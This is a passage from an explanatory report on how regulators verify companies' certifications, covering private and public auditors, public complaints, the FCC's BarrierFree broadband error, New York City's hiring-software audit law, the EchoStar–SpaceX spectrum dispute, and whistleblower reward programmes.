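Private auditors can provide specialist knowledge and enough people to check everyone. They may also be quicker than an agency with a backlog like the FCC's. Public auditors do not depend on the audited company for fees, and they can use legal powers to obtain records that a company would rather withhold. But politicians can stop their audits, as Congress did with the Federal Election Commission's random ones, and officials may have ties to the industry. The PCAOB's chair and his chief of staff both used to work for Ernst & Young.

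Private auditors can do most of the checking as long as the regulator decides who audits whom, sets a fee that covers the work, and pays independent experts to repeat a random sample of the audits without notice. The Gujarat experiment supports this combination, and Italy's reform separately supports taking the choice of auditor away from the audited party. Rules that let companies choose their auditors and only limit how long each may stay have a worse record, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting.

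Repeating an audit is harder when the result depends on judgement. Companies buy carbon credits to offset their emissions, and project developers hire auditors to confirm how much carbon their projects have saved. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles argued in *Science* that these auditors cannot guarantee the credits, partly because they unconsciously favour their clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). The registry Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that the pair had picked 95 of 2,485 projects, all already known to overstate their credits. Verra is right that such a sample cannot show how often auditors fail. But Giles told Mongabay, in *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), that a single audit had involved more than 100 judgements. An engineer can measure a chimney again in under an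 hour, whereas a second opinion on 100 judgements could cost as much as the first audit, and the two auditors could still honestly disagree.

Random assignment also works less well when few auditors understand the subject, as may be true of tests on advanced AI models. Vannutelli found that random assignment improved finances more when the auditors had more expertise, so a regulator gains less from choosing among independent but poorly qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would save money but also give the auditor and the client more time to become friendly.

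## Complaints from the public: what they detect and what they miss

Every audit costs somebody money. Complaints cost the regulator less, because it pays only to follow up reported cases. They can also come at any time and concern any licensee, whereas most licensees are rarely audited. But the public has no duty to look for violations, and several things have to happen before the regulator hears about one.

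### The steps of a complaint

For a complaint to work, someone has to see the conduct, realise that it breaks a rule and report it, and the agency has to receive the report and act on it. A hiker may pass a radio mast without noticing that it carries no equipment. A shop assistant may know how many hours she worked last week, but not that the law entitles her to extra pay for some of them. Her colleague may know the law but decide that complaining isn't worth the risk. A complaint that is made can still end up in the wrong department. The complainant need not have seen the company's certification if the regulator compares the complaint with what the company signed.

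Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a position to observe a violation has a 20% chance of noticing it. Of those who notice, 30% recognise it as a violation, and 10% of those report it. The chance that any one observer complains is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6%. If *n* observers act independently of each other, the chance of at least one complaint is:

1 − (1 − 0.006)^*n*

| Observers | Chance of at least one complaint | Chance that at least one reaches the right office, if three in four go astray |
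|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 45% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 78% |

A regulator can make each step more likely by explaining the rules, simplifying the form or answering the phone. If twice as many people reported what they recognised, ten observers would produce a complaint about 11% of the time instead of 6%. But encouraging complaints doesn't help when there are no observers. There may be none outside the company for a missing microwave link between two masts, or for a safety test that an AI developer says it ran on its own computers.

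The formula also assumes that observers act independently, so the table overstates the protection a large audience gives. Suppose instead that in 30% of cases every observer knows the rule and in the other 70% none of them does. With ten observers, the chance of a complaint falls only from 5.8% to 5.5%. With 1,000 observers, it falls from 99.8% to 30%, because adding observers doesn't help in the cases where none of them knows the rule. Shared fear has the same effect, as does the belief that somebody else must already have complained.

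### How often workers complain

The agencies that enforce labour law depend heavily on complaints. In the United States, workers' complaints started 78% of the inspections conducted in 2004 by the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces minimum wage and overtime law. *Complaint-driven regulation* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) takes that figure from a 2005 study by David Weil and Amanda Pyles, and reports that complaints started 19% of OSHA's workplace safety inspections between 2006 and 2016. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, relies entirely on employees' complaints.

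An inspection system that relies on complaints sends inspectors to the right places if workers complain most where violations are most common. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* tested whether they do under the main federal laws on pay and workplace safety. Complaint rates varied widely between industries, but actual compliance explained only a relatively small part of the complaint activity.

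Differences in complaint rates between industries are a worse problem than a low overall rate. If workers in every industry reported one violation in 100, the agency would miss 99% of violations but would still learn which industries had the most. Suppose instead that one industry has 1,000 violations and workers report 1% of them, while another has 200 and workers report 10%. The agency receives 10 complaints from the first industry and 20 from the second. If it assigns inspectors in proportion to complaints, it will send twice as many to the second industry, even though that industry has a fifth as many violations.

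An agency cannot work out from its own records how often violations lead to complaints, because those records largely omit violations that nobody reported. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, therefore surveyed workers in shops and food service about both. They found that 38% of workers had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5% complained to somebody, usually their own management, and just 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. Fear of retaliation accounts for part of this gap. Union members complained to the government at eight times the rate of non-members, although unionised workplaces may differ from others in other ways that make complaining easier.

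The 1.4% can go into the formula in place of the invented 0.6%. If an employer underpays ten people and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of them tells an agency is about 13%. With 50 underpaid workers it is about 51%, and with 100 about 76%. These figures are probably too high for the larger employers, because workers under the same manager are likely to have the same fear of speaking up, so their decisions are not independent.

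The survey's figures can also be used to estimate how much a regulator may infer from silence, which Bork and Wright disagreed about. Suppose a labour agency knows that 38% of these workers have experienced a violation, and that only those workers report one. If a particular worker hasn't reported anything, the agency should lower its estimate of the chance that this worker has experienced a violation from 38% to 37.7%. Low-paid workers have more to fear from complaining than television viewers do, so the FCC's audiences may have been more willing to do so. But underpaid workers are also unusually well placed to notice a violation, because they are the ones losing money.

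### BarrierFree and the 62 million

A complaint about a false filing with the FCC shows how an outsider can succeed and how much help they may need. In 2018, American broadband providers had to tell the FCC twice a year, on Form 477, where they offered service and how many subscribers they had. Fixed broadband providers listed their coverage by census block, the smallest area the census uses. Starks (2019), in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks, Dissenting*, explains that a provider could list a block if it served, or could readily serve, a single location there. Some blocks in western states cover more than 250 square miles, so even a truthful form could make coverage look much better than it was.

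BarrierFree is a small internet provider whose customers are mostly on Fire Island, off the coast of New York. In March 2018 it filed its first Form 477, which claimed very fast service in every census block of seven states and Washington, DC, where nearly 62 million people lived. If the claim had been true, BarrierFree would have become the country's fourth-largest internet provider six months after reporting no coverage.

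The FCC included BarrierFree's figures in the draft of its annual broadband report. On 19 February 2019 it announced that the number of Americans without access to fast fixed broadband had fallen from 26.1 million at the end of 2016 to 19.4 million a year later. On 5 March, Free Press, a campaign group for media and internet policy, wrote to the FCC to say that BarrierFree's data were wrong.

Telecompetitor's *FCC Broadband Report Error Fixed, Still Gives Thumbs Up on Deployment Pace* quotes Free Press as reasoning that a newcomer could not go from no census blocks to almost 1.5 million in six months. When Free Press looked more closely, it found that BarrierFree appeared to have submitted a list of every block in each state where the company claimed any service. Starks adds that Verizon was the only other company to report the same combination of speeds, which it did for its fibre network,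 and that BarrierFree's website did not advertise fibre at any speed.

The corrected number of people without access was 21.3 million, which reduced the year's improvement from 26% to 18%. Starks found it incredible that an error of 62 million left the report's conclusions unchanged. BarrierFree's claim changed the national total by only 1.9 million because nearly all of those 62 million people could already get fast broadband from another company. The error was serious for the 1.9 million, because the FCC had counted them as having a service that nobody offered them. They knew best that they had no fast broadband, but few can have known that a company on Fire Island claimed to provide it.

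#### Why the FCC missed it

The FCC held the data for almost eleven months without catching the error. Starks lists four warning signs:

- BarrierFree's growth was implausible.
- It claimed every block in every state where it operated.
- The speeds did not fit the wireless technology it reported using.
- Nobody familiar with the industry would believe that the whole of New York State had suddenly acquired fibre-speed service.

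A computer could have flagged at least the first three when the form came in. Starks recommended such automatic checks and suggested using machine learning to find less obvious anomalies.

The FCC had already been warning BarrierFree about missing data since 2015 and had raised concerns about the March 2018 filing, according to Engadget's *FCC chairman cited false broadband data in spite of warnings*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. The figures from that filing still went into the national total.

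BarrierFree told MediaPost that part of its submission "was parsed incorrectly in the upload process", and that a government shutdown had prevented it from sending a correction in time. Free Press could show that the claim in the submission was false without knowing whether this explanation was true or having evidence of the company's intent. That is an advantage over complaints that depend on an insider revealing a lie.

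#### What the fine covered

In 2020 the FCC proposed to fine BarrierFree $163,912, the legal maximum. The fine did not cover the claim about 62 million people. Wireless Estimator's *FCC dings a New York ISP with a $164K fine* explains that the original March 2018 filing fell outside a one-year time limit, as did the company's failure to file anything before 2018. The proposed fine was for:

- a revised version of the March 2018 filing and the filings of September 2019 and March 2020, in which BarrierFree apparently reported far more subscribers than there were homes in the areas it served
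- the coverage data due in March 2019, which it apparently never filed
- inaccurate and incomplete answers to the FCC's investigators.

Keller and Heckman's *Telecom Alert* counts 27 missed filings and four inaccurate ones, and reports that BarrierFree said it had thought filing was voluntary. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Fines Form 477 Failures, 'Rip and Replace' Worries Rural Providers* reports that the FCC penalised only one of the 27 missed filings, and that officials said this was the agency's first fine over inaccurate Form 477 data. Two commissioners thought the penalty too light. One of them, Jessica Rosenworcel, argued that the FCC could have avoided the time limit by treating a missing form as a violation that continued until the company filed it. The $163,912 penalty was only a proposal, and BarrierFree had the right to contest it.

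Free Press's letter reached the FCC about a year after the original filing, just before or just after the time limit for a penalty expired. A complaint can therefore correct the record but come too late for a penalty. Complaints are particularly likely to be late because outsiders often cannot start checking until the regulator publishes its data.

#### The part that public data played

Next TV's *FCC: Revised Broadband Deployment Report Still Shows Significant Progress* reports that the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, welcomed the discovery as a result of the agency's policy of publishing coverage data. No BarrierFree customer could have found the error from what they could see locally. Free Press found it because the FCC had collected every provider's claims in the same format and released them together, so one researcher could compare a company's claims with those of its competitors and with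 its own past claims. The 39 GHz filings that GAO's interviewees had praised for being public were much harder for a sceptic to check, because doing so meant travelling to the sites.

But BarrierFree's claim was absurd, and the FCC still published it. A provider that exaggerated its coverage by 10% would not have stood out in the national data, so Free Press would have had no reason to write a letter about it. The case is good evidence that a skilled outsider with public data can spot a gross error, but it is little evidence of how many ordinary exaggerations go unnoticed, and those may do more harm in total.

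### Correcting the map, one location at a time

A regulator needs help from people with local knowledge to find ordinary exaggerations. In August 2019, three months after the corrected report, the FCC adopted a rule that required fixed broadband providers to submit detailed maps of their networks. The rule also set up a process for the public to comment on the maps' accuracy. The FCC's current system lets outsiders file formal challenges, and the agency updates the map where a challenge shows an error.

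A lot of money now depends on these corrections. Federal agencies use the FCC's map to decide which areas need subsidised networks, and the largest programme alone has more than $42 billion to distribute. If a provider falsely claims to serve a village, the village may miss out on a subsidy, so its residents, who are the most likely to notice the mistake, have a strong reason to complain.

GAO's *Broadband Deployment* (2026), published in August, reports that some participants in the subsidy programmes and other interested parties called the challenge process burdensome and unclear. A small town or provider may struggle to challenge a large number of locations at once, as it must if a company has wrongly claimed to serve the whole area. GAO recommended that the FCC contact smaller communities and providers, including tribal governments, to find out what problems they have when filing challenges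 in bulk, and the FCC agreed.

GAO collected these views from people who deal with the process and did not measure how many errors remain on the map. If those people are right, the remaining errors are spread unevenly. Suppose a provider wrongly claims to serve 1,000 homes in a city and 1,000 in a group of rural towns. The city has staff who can prepare a challenge and gets 800 of its errors corrected, while the towns get only 100 corrected. The city then has 200 errors left and the towns have 900. An official who used the number of challenges to judge where the map is inaccurate would wrongly conclude that the city had the bigger problem.

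In this case, the public notices the violation, understands it and wants to report it, but is held back by the burden of reporting. That is one of the easier problems for a regulator to fix. For instance, it could let a town challenge a provider's coverage claims for an entire area based on a random sample of homes, then require the provider to prove which locations it serves.

### New York City's law on hiring software

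Complaining is harder when a violation hides the facts that a complainant would need. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day.

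The main measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

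The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. Applicants who get a rejection email cannot tell whether software or a person made the decision. The required notice is meant to tell them, but if an employer illegally sends no notice, applicants have no reason to suspect a violation. An incomplete public file caused the same problem in the postcard renewals. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply. A company with no bias audit on its website may be breaking the law or may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that it doesn't have to publish one.

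#### What the state found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's account of the review is second-hand and written for employers who might want legal advice, but it gives some specific figures.

The state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department (the failure rate in the last column of the table above). Complaints made in other ways may have reached it more often, although the auditors also criticised the instructions on the department's website.

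The department had also reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had published, and had found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. Nobody had established that all 17 broke the law, and one company may have had several. If all of them were real and included the department's single finding, the department's review had a sensitivity *d* of about 6%. According to DLA Piper, the state's auditors attributed the difference to department staff not using their own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

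That failure concerns audits more than complaints, but it affects complaints too, because even a caller who got through would have reached an agency that had trouble recognising a violation in a document in front of it. With a specific complaint, the staff might have known where to look. The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to route complaints properly, train staff to handle them, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

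#### What outsiders could find

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and four other outside researchers tried to do for this law what Free Press did for the broadband report. They set out to collect every bias audit published under the law up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations.

The search took hundreds of hours over more than a year, because the city kept no public collection of the audits. Employers put them on careers pages, in privacy policies or in job descriptions. Some posted the new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which erased the old results. Of the 25 reports the team found from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool.

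The team found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applicants. Companies for which the team found no audit may still have been following the law, because much of that software may fall outside it and some companies may not use it to hire in New York. An outsider cannot tell whether a given company is exempt or breaking the law, which makes it difficult to write a complaint.

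The audits often left out information that readers need. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 83%, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for most applicants. Some employers used invented test data, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator.

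Missing data can change a result substantially. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the best-performing group had a selection rate of 50%. The published impact ratio would be 0.8. If there were another 100 applicants of unknown race, all of whom belonged to the first group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 20% (if the tool rejected them all) to 70% (if it selected them all), and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. When the researchers applied this method to the published audits that disclosed enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind that figure is extreme. Under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

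The researchers knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the agency in a standard, machine-readable format, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. This would give outsiders roughly what Free Press had. It would also let the city see who had stopped filing, although the city would still need another way to find employers that had never filed.

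### What complaints do well

Complaints are more valuable than these failures suggest, largely because they save public money and staff time. The FCC spent months of its field agents' time on six driving routes, whereas Free Press exposed the largest error in the national broadband data from a desk, at no public expense.

People who live or work near a violation also know things that an inspector would struggle to learn. A resident knows whether the internet works in her own kitchen, in bad weather as well as good. She is there every day, so a company cannot prepare for her checks the way factories could prepare for a pollution monitor that ran every sixth day. FCC staff drew on this local knowledge when they chose routes for their drive tests partly on the basis of complaints.

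A complaint can be good evidence of a violation even where the absence of complaints is not good evidence of compliance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 licensees are in violation. One in ten violators draws a complaint, as does one in 100 compliant licensees, because some complainants are mistaken or, like a rival company, have an interest in the outcome. The regulator receives 10 justified complaints and 9 unjustified ones. If it investigates all 19, it finds a violation about 53% of the time, compared with 10% for random audits. It should follow up those complaints, although they will not lead it to the other 90 violators.

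Complaints can also make an agency act on violations it could already have known about. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a nationwide experiment in China in which volunteers appealed to local regulators about companies that had exceeded pollution limits. The researchers randomly assigned companies to public appeals on social media, private appeals, or none. Public appeals substantially reduced later violations and emissions, while private ones had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to a post, which suggests that they responded to its visibility. Because the volunteers worked from monitoring data that already showed the violations, the experiment did not test whether people living near the factories would have noticed the pollution without the monitors.

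## Complaints from rivals and employees

Rivals and employees can expose false certifications that no customer would notice. Few people who live near a radio mast know which frequencies it uses, let alone whether its owner covers 70% of a licence area. A rival company has engineers who can find out, and it may gain a great deal if the regulator takes the licence away. An employee may know even more if she drew the coverage map. But a rival will make whatever complaints are profitable, and an employee may lose her job for speaking up. Either may also drop the matter once the accused company offers a deal.

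### What EchoStar promised to build

A dispute between EchoStar and SpaceX shows that a rival's complaint can be very useful but may settle little. It began with the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint, two of the four national mobile networks in the United States. The Justice Department wanted a fourth network to replace Sprint, so the satellite television company DISH bought the Boost Mobile brand for about $1.4 billion and in 2019 promised the FCC that it would build a 5G network. DISH became part of EchoStar in 2023.

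Some of the promises concerned particular bands. The important one here is AWS-4, a pair of bands near 2 GHz that EchoStar could use for both phone masts and satellites. The final requirement for AWS-4 is to offer service from masts to at least 70% of the people in each licence area. A separate nationwide promise was that at least 70% of Americans would have access to 5G downloads at 35 Mbps or more by June 2023, which DISH had to verify with drive tests.

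In September 2023 the FCC confirmed that DISH had met its June 2023 targets for each band and accepted DISH's proposed method for the drive tests. The FCC noted in its letter that DISH would pay for the tests and an independent third party would oversee them. Rhodes and McVeigh report in *EchoStar Says SpaceX’s 2 GHz FCC Filings Represent ‘Anticompetitive’ Attempts* that the company certified in March 2024 that it had passed.

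On 17 September 2024 EchoStar asked for more time to finish the network. FCC staff agreed within three days without asking for public comment. They moved a June 2025 deadline for four blocks of spectrum to December 2026, and the final deadline to June 2028. In return, EchoStar promised to speed up construction under some of its other licences and to cover 80% of the population by the end of 2024. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, called the decision the worst abuse of process he had seen in his twelve years at the agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar’s 2 GHz Spectrum Rights* (2025). VTel Wireless, a small carrier in Vermont, asked the FCC to reconsider. In January 2025 EchoStar reported that it covered just over 80% of the population.

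### What SpaceX measured

SpaceX wanted the 2 GHz band for satellites that connect directly to mobile phones. In March 2025 it told the FCC that EchoStar's satellite rights in the band had expired. On 14 April it added measurements that it said showed EchoStar used less than 5% of what one would expect from "an actual wireless network operator". In May it claimed that up to 99% of the AWS-4 spectrum was idle.

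The measurements came from a Starlink satellite, whose antennas can record how much power reaches them at each frequency. Payload's *SpaceX’s Spectrum Surveillance Ups Ante in FCC Fight* reports that SpaceX examined areas in Alaska, the Northeast and the West, and found much less activity in EchoStar's bands than in other networks' bands. No ordinary complainant could have produced this evidence, and EchoStar could not have prepared for the test the way Volkswagen prepared for laboratory tests.

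EchoStar called the method "completely nonsensical" because its obligations depended on population, but SpaceX had measured geographic areas. If a network covers 80% of a region's people, who live on 10% of its land, tests at the homes of randomly chosen residents will find coverage eight times out of ten, while tests at random points on the map will find it only once in ten. SpaceX's measurements also reflected traffic, and a new network with few customers transmits less than a busy one. The licences required EchoStar to provide a signal and offer service, which it could do even if hardly anyone signed up.

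EchoStar also said that independent drive tests had led the FCC to confirm the network's coverage, use and quality. The tests were stronger evidence than a map, and they verified the nationwide speed promise. But they could not show that EchoStar had reached 70% of the people in each AWS-4 licence area, and EchoStar completed them before it filed the December 2024 construction claims that the FCC later investigated.

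### Checks by outsiders

Two other critics compared those claims with EchoStar's technical filings. Spectrum Financial Partners, a consulting firm, saw "serious reasons to doubt" that EchoStar had met its deadlines but did not assert a violation, according to Communications Daily's *EchoStar Finds Allies and Faces New Questions in Twin FCC Probes* (2025). The firm objected that EchoStar had used its 600 MHz spectrum for the uplink when it claimed coverage in higher bands. Signals at 600 MHz travel farther, so this could make coverage in the higher bands look better than it was. ICLE, an Oregon think tank, noted that EchoStar's filings counted a place as covered if a phone could send data at 56 kilobits per second (kbps), about the speed of a dial-up modem. In its regular coverage reports to the FCC, EchoStar used 320 kbps for voice calls alone.

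ICLE recalculated coverage around Pittsburgh from those regular reports and found that EchoStar reached about 67% of the population, compared with the slightly over 82% claimed in the construction filings. The lower uplink threshold might explain some of the gap. But reducing the threshold from 1,000 to 320 kbps had added only 0.15 percentage points to coverage, so ICLE thought it implausible that a further reduction to 56 kbps would add more than 15. The same method indicated that EchoStar had met its target in Harrisburg, so the method did not produce a shortfall in every market. EchoStar had apparently met that target three months before it offered to do so in exchange for the extension.

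In a second filing, ICLE pointed to maps showing coverage in corners of the Sacramento, Miami and Memphis markets where EchoStar had no visible sites. The signal might have come from a neighbouring market, but another company held the relevant licence there. ICLE acknowledged that unusual terrain could explain some of this coverage, and asked the FCC to obtain separate maps for each licence.

None of these checks settled whether EchoStar's certifications were true:

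| Evidence | What it tested | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| DISH's drive tests | Download speeds, for the nationwide promise | Coverage in each licence area, and the filings of December 2024 |
| SpaceX's satellite measurements | Signal power in three areas | What share of the population could get service |
| Spectrum Financial's field measurements | Activity in EchoStar's bands in Oregon | Other states, and service that few customers used |
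| ICLE's recalculation | Whether two sets of EchoStar's filings agreed | Which set, if either, matched the signal on the ground |

A drive test of each band in a random sample of licence areas, with an agreed minimum uplink speed, could have answered the question. The FCC's field agents had done similar work in 2018 and 2019.

### From the chairman's letter to the sale

On 9 May 2025 Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, wrote to EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, that "questions remain" about the December filings and that he had asked staff to investigate. Fierce Network's *FCC questions EchoStar about how it's using 5G spectrum* also quotes Ergen's reply that the company had "met or exceeded" all its commitments. On 12 May the FCC asked for public comment on VTel's petition and on EchoStar's satellite use of the 2 GHz band, including whether to let other satellite companies use it.

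The investigation hurt EchoStar long before it reached a conclusion. The company said it could not sensibly invest in a network while the FCC might take away its licences. It withheld interest payments of about $326 million on 30 May and about $183 million on 2 June, though it later said it would pay both. Newspapers reported that it was considering bankruptcy. Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar’s 5G build, spectrum use* cites a Bloomberg report that President Trump met Carr and Ergen in June and encouraged them to reach a deal.

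In late August EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion. In the title of its press release, it described the sale as a step toward resolving the FCC's inquiries. On 7 September it agreed to sell its AWS-4 licences and some others to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The next day, Carr wrote to Ergen that he had directed staff to dismiss VTel's petition, confirm EchoStar's exclusive rights to AWS-4, and find that EchoStar had satisfied its buildout obligations "in view of the company's current FCC milestones". The 2024 extension had relaxed those milestones, so the finding would not show whether EchoStar could have met the original ones.

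In April, FCC's *Order* (2026) ended the satellite inquiry on the ground that EchoStar's use of the band no longer mattered once it had agreed to sell. The order also rejected opening the band to new applicants, a step SpaceX had urged before it became the buyer. In May, FCC's *Order on Reconsideration* (2026) dismissed VTel's petition because the company had not shown a direct injury, and so did not consider whether the extension was justified. Neither order reports a measurement of EchoStar's network.

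The FCC approved the sale to SpaceX on the same day it dismissed VTel's petition. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) calls the spectrum "underutilized", which supports SpaceX's main complaint. This is consistent with the instruction to find that EchoStar had complied, because a company can meet a coverage requirement and still make little use of its spectrum. The order also waived the requirement to build masts in these bands and set new buildout conditions for SpaceX's satellite service.

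### Who sets the agenda

SpaceX strongly influenced what the FCC examined. The company chose the band, supplied the measure of use and proposed the remedy, and the FCC asked much the same questions in its notice on satellite service. Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed Partners, called SpaceX "EchoStar’s self-appointed buildout watchdog" and thought the inquiry clearly originated with it, according to Communications Daily's *SpaceX Seen as Benefactor in FCC Probe of EchoStar's 5G Buildout*. The timing fits his view but does not prove what persuaded Carr, who had objected to the extension in September 2024, months before SpaceX filed its measurements.

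A satellite reading is equally accurate whether a competitor or a regulator takes it, so SpaceX's interest in the outcome is no reason to dismiss its evidence. That interest matters more for what SpaceX left out, since it had no reason to measure bands it did not want or to choose a test that would make EchoStar look good. Many of EchoStar's defenders also had interests in the outcome. They included companies that owned its towers, contractors that built its network, and an association of rural carriers, some of which leased its spectrum.

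A regulator can use a rival's complaint to decide where to look first, then choose its own test and apply it to all the company's licences. It should also be willing to finish the investigation even if the rival loses interest. The FCC had practical reasons to stop, since the buyers would face new conditions and a finding against EchoStar might only have delayed them. But the public still doesn't know whether the Pittsburgh figure was right, and other licensees don't know whether the FCC would accept a 56 kbps uplink as 5G service.

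The outcome is mixed as a deterrent. The inquiry was very costly for EchoStar, but it would have been just as costly if every certification were true. EchoStar then made sales worth about $40 billion, whereas it could have lost licences if it had been found to have missed its targets. A company tempted to certify falsely might conclude that an ambitious rival is a greater risk to it than a false certification.

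### Why rivals stay silent

Most licensees have no company like SpaceX watching them. Even a company that wants a competitor's spectrum may gain little by exposing a false certification, because the FCC would normally auction the licence and another bidder might win. The FCC made a similar point when it dismissed VTel's petition, saying that VTel could get the licences only if EchoStar lost them, the FCC held an auction and VTel outbid everyone else.

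A company that complains also risks a complaint in return. EchoStar responded to SpaceX's measurements partly by saying that SpaceX had never publicly filed a detailed report on how it used its own spectrum. Suppose a complaint costs a company 200,000 to prepare and has a 20% chance of winning it business worth 5 million. The expected net gain is 800,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the competitor retaliates with a complaint that costs the company 20 million, the expected loss of 2 million outweighs the gain, so the company does not complain.

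A competitor may stay silent to protect itself, and this risk is greatest when a whole industry has the same bad habit. None of the three carriers whose 4G maps did badly in the FCC's drive tests would have benefited from an argument about how carriers draw maps, and the challenge came from rural carriers and the state of Vermont. In the EchoStar case, the analyst Blair Levin observed in Fierce Network's *EchoStar* that the largest carriers had filed no comments by early June 2025, although they had considerable influence with the FCC. He did not explain their silence. The Competitive Carriers Association defended EchoStar and warned that action against it could set a harmful precedent for other bands.

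### What employees expose

Employees can reveal things that no outside measurement would show, such as an instruction to install equipment for a week and then remove it. The best-known evidence on how often they do so comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found the cases mainly through shareholder lawsuits, screened out weak ones, and traced who first exposed each one.

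No single group dominated. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, journalists and industry-specific regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the SEC, which polices securities fraud, for only 7%. Employees took a considerable risk. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or being given substantially different duties. Because of how the researchers built their sample, the 17% is a share of the frauds that came to light, not the chance that an employee who knows about a fraud will report it.

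The same economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds are never detected. When the firm failed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Investors and journalists were also suspicious of these companies. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) compares former Andersen clients with other companies by how often frauds that began before the collapse were detected.

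Suppose outsiders expose fraud at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny detects at most one fraud in three. It may detect fewer, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The economists' actual estimate was also about one in three. They concluded that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

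The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. If a lax auditor had attracted or encouraged fraud, more frauds would have come to light among its clients anyway, and the normal detection rate would be higher than one in three. The economists looked for this and found little sign that Andersen's clients had been unusual. If both studies are roughly right, employees bring at most about 6% of frauds to light (17% of a third). Securities fraud differs from false certification to a regulator, so neither figure carries over directly. But a regulator that suddenly has to recheck all the clients of one discredited examiner could use the same method, comparing the results with its usual detection rate.

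### Paying for information

An underpaid shop assistant can recover wages if her complaint succeeds, but an engineer who reports a false coverage map usually gets nothing and may lose her career. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, gives people a financial reason to report fraud by letting them sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

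The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it takes over, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of what the government recovers. If it declines, she can continue alone for 25% to 30%. Defendants may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. SpaceX could stop complaining about EchoStar without anyone's permission, but a whistleblower cannot simply settle in private, because the court and the Attorney General must consent before she drops the case.

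The Justice Department reported that whistleblowers filed 979 of these suits in fiscal year 2024, then a record. Such suits produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the department obtained under the Act that year.

The SEC has run a similar programme for violations of securities law since 2011. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, and they can remain anonymous if they use a lawyer. In fiscal year 2024 it paid $255 million to 47 people and received 24,980 tips. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those, so the number of tips is a poor guide to how much wrongdoing people have seen. Reading them also takes time the SEC could spend on other cases.

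There is some evidence that rewards lead employees to report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act often applies, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not account for the whole gap. Companies worry that employees who hope for a large payment will go straight to the government instead of letting managers fix a problem. The SEC's rules reduce that risk by treating an employee who reports internally first, then goes to the SEC within 120 days, as if she had gone to the SEC on the day of her internal report.

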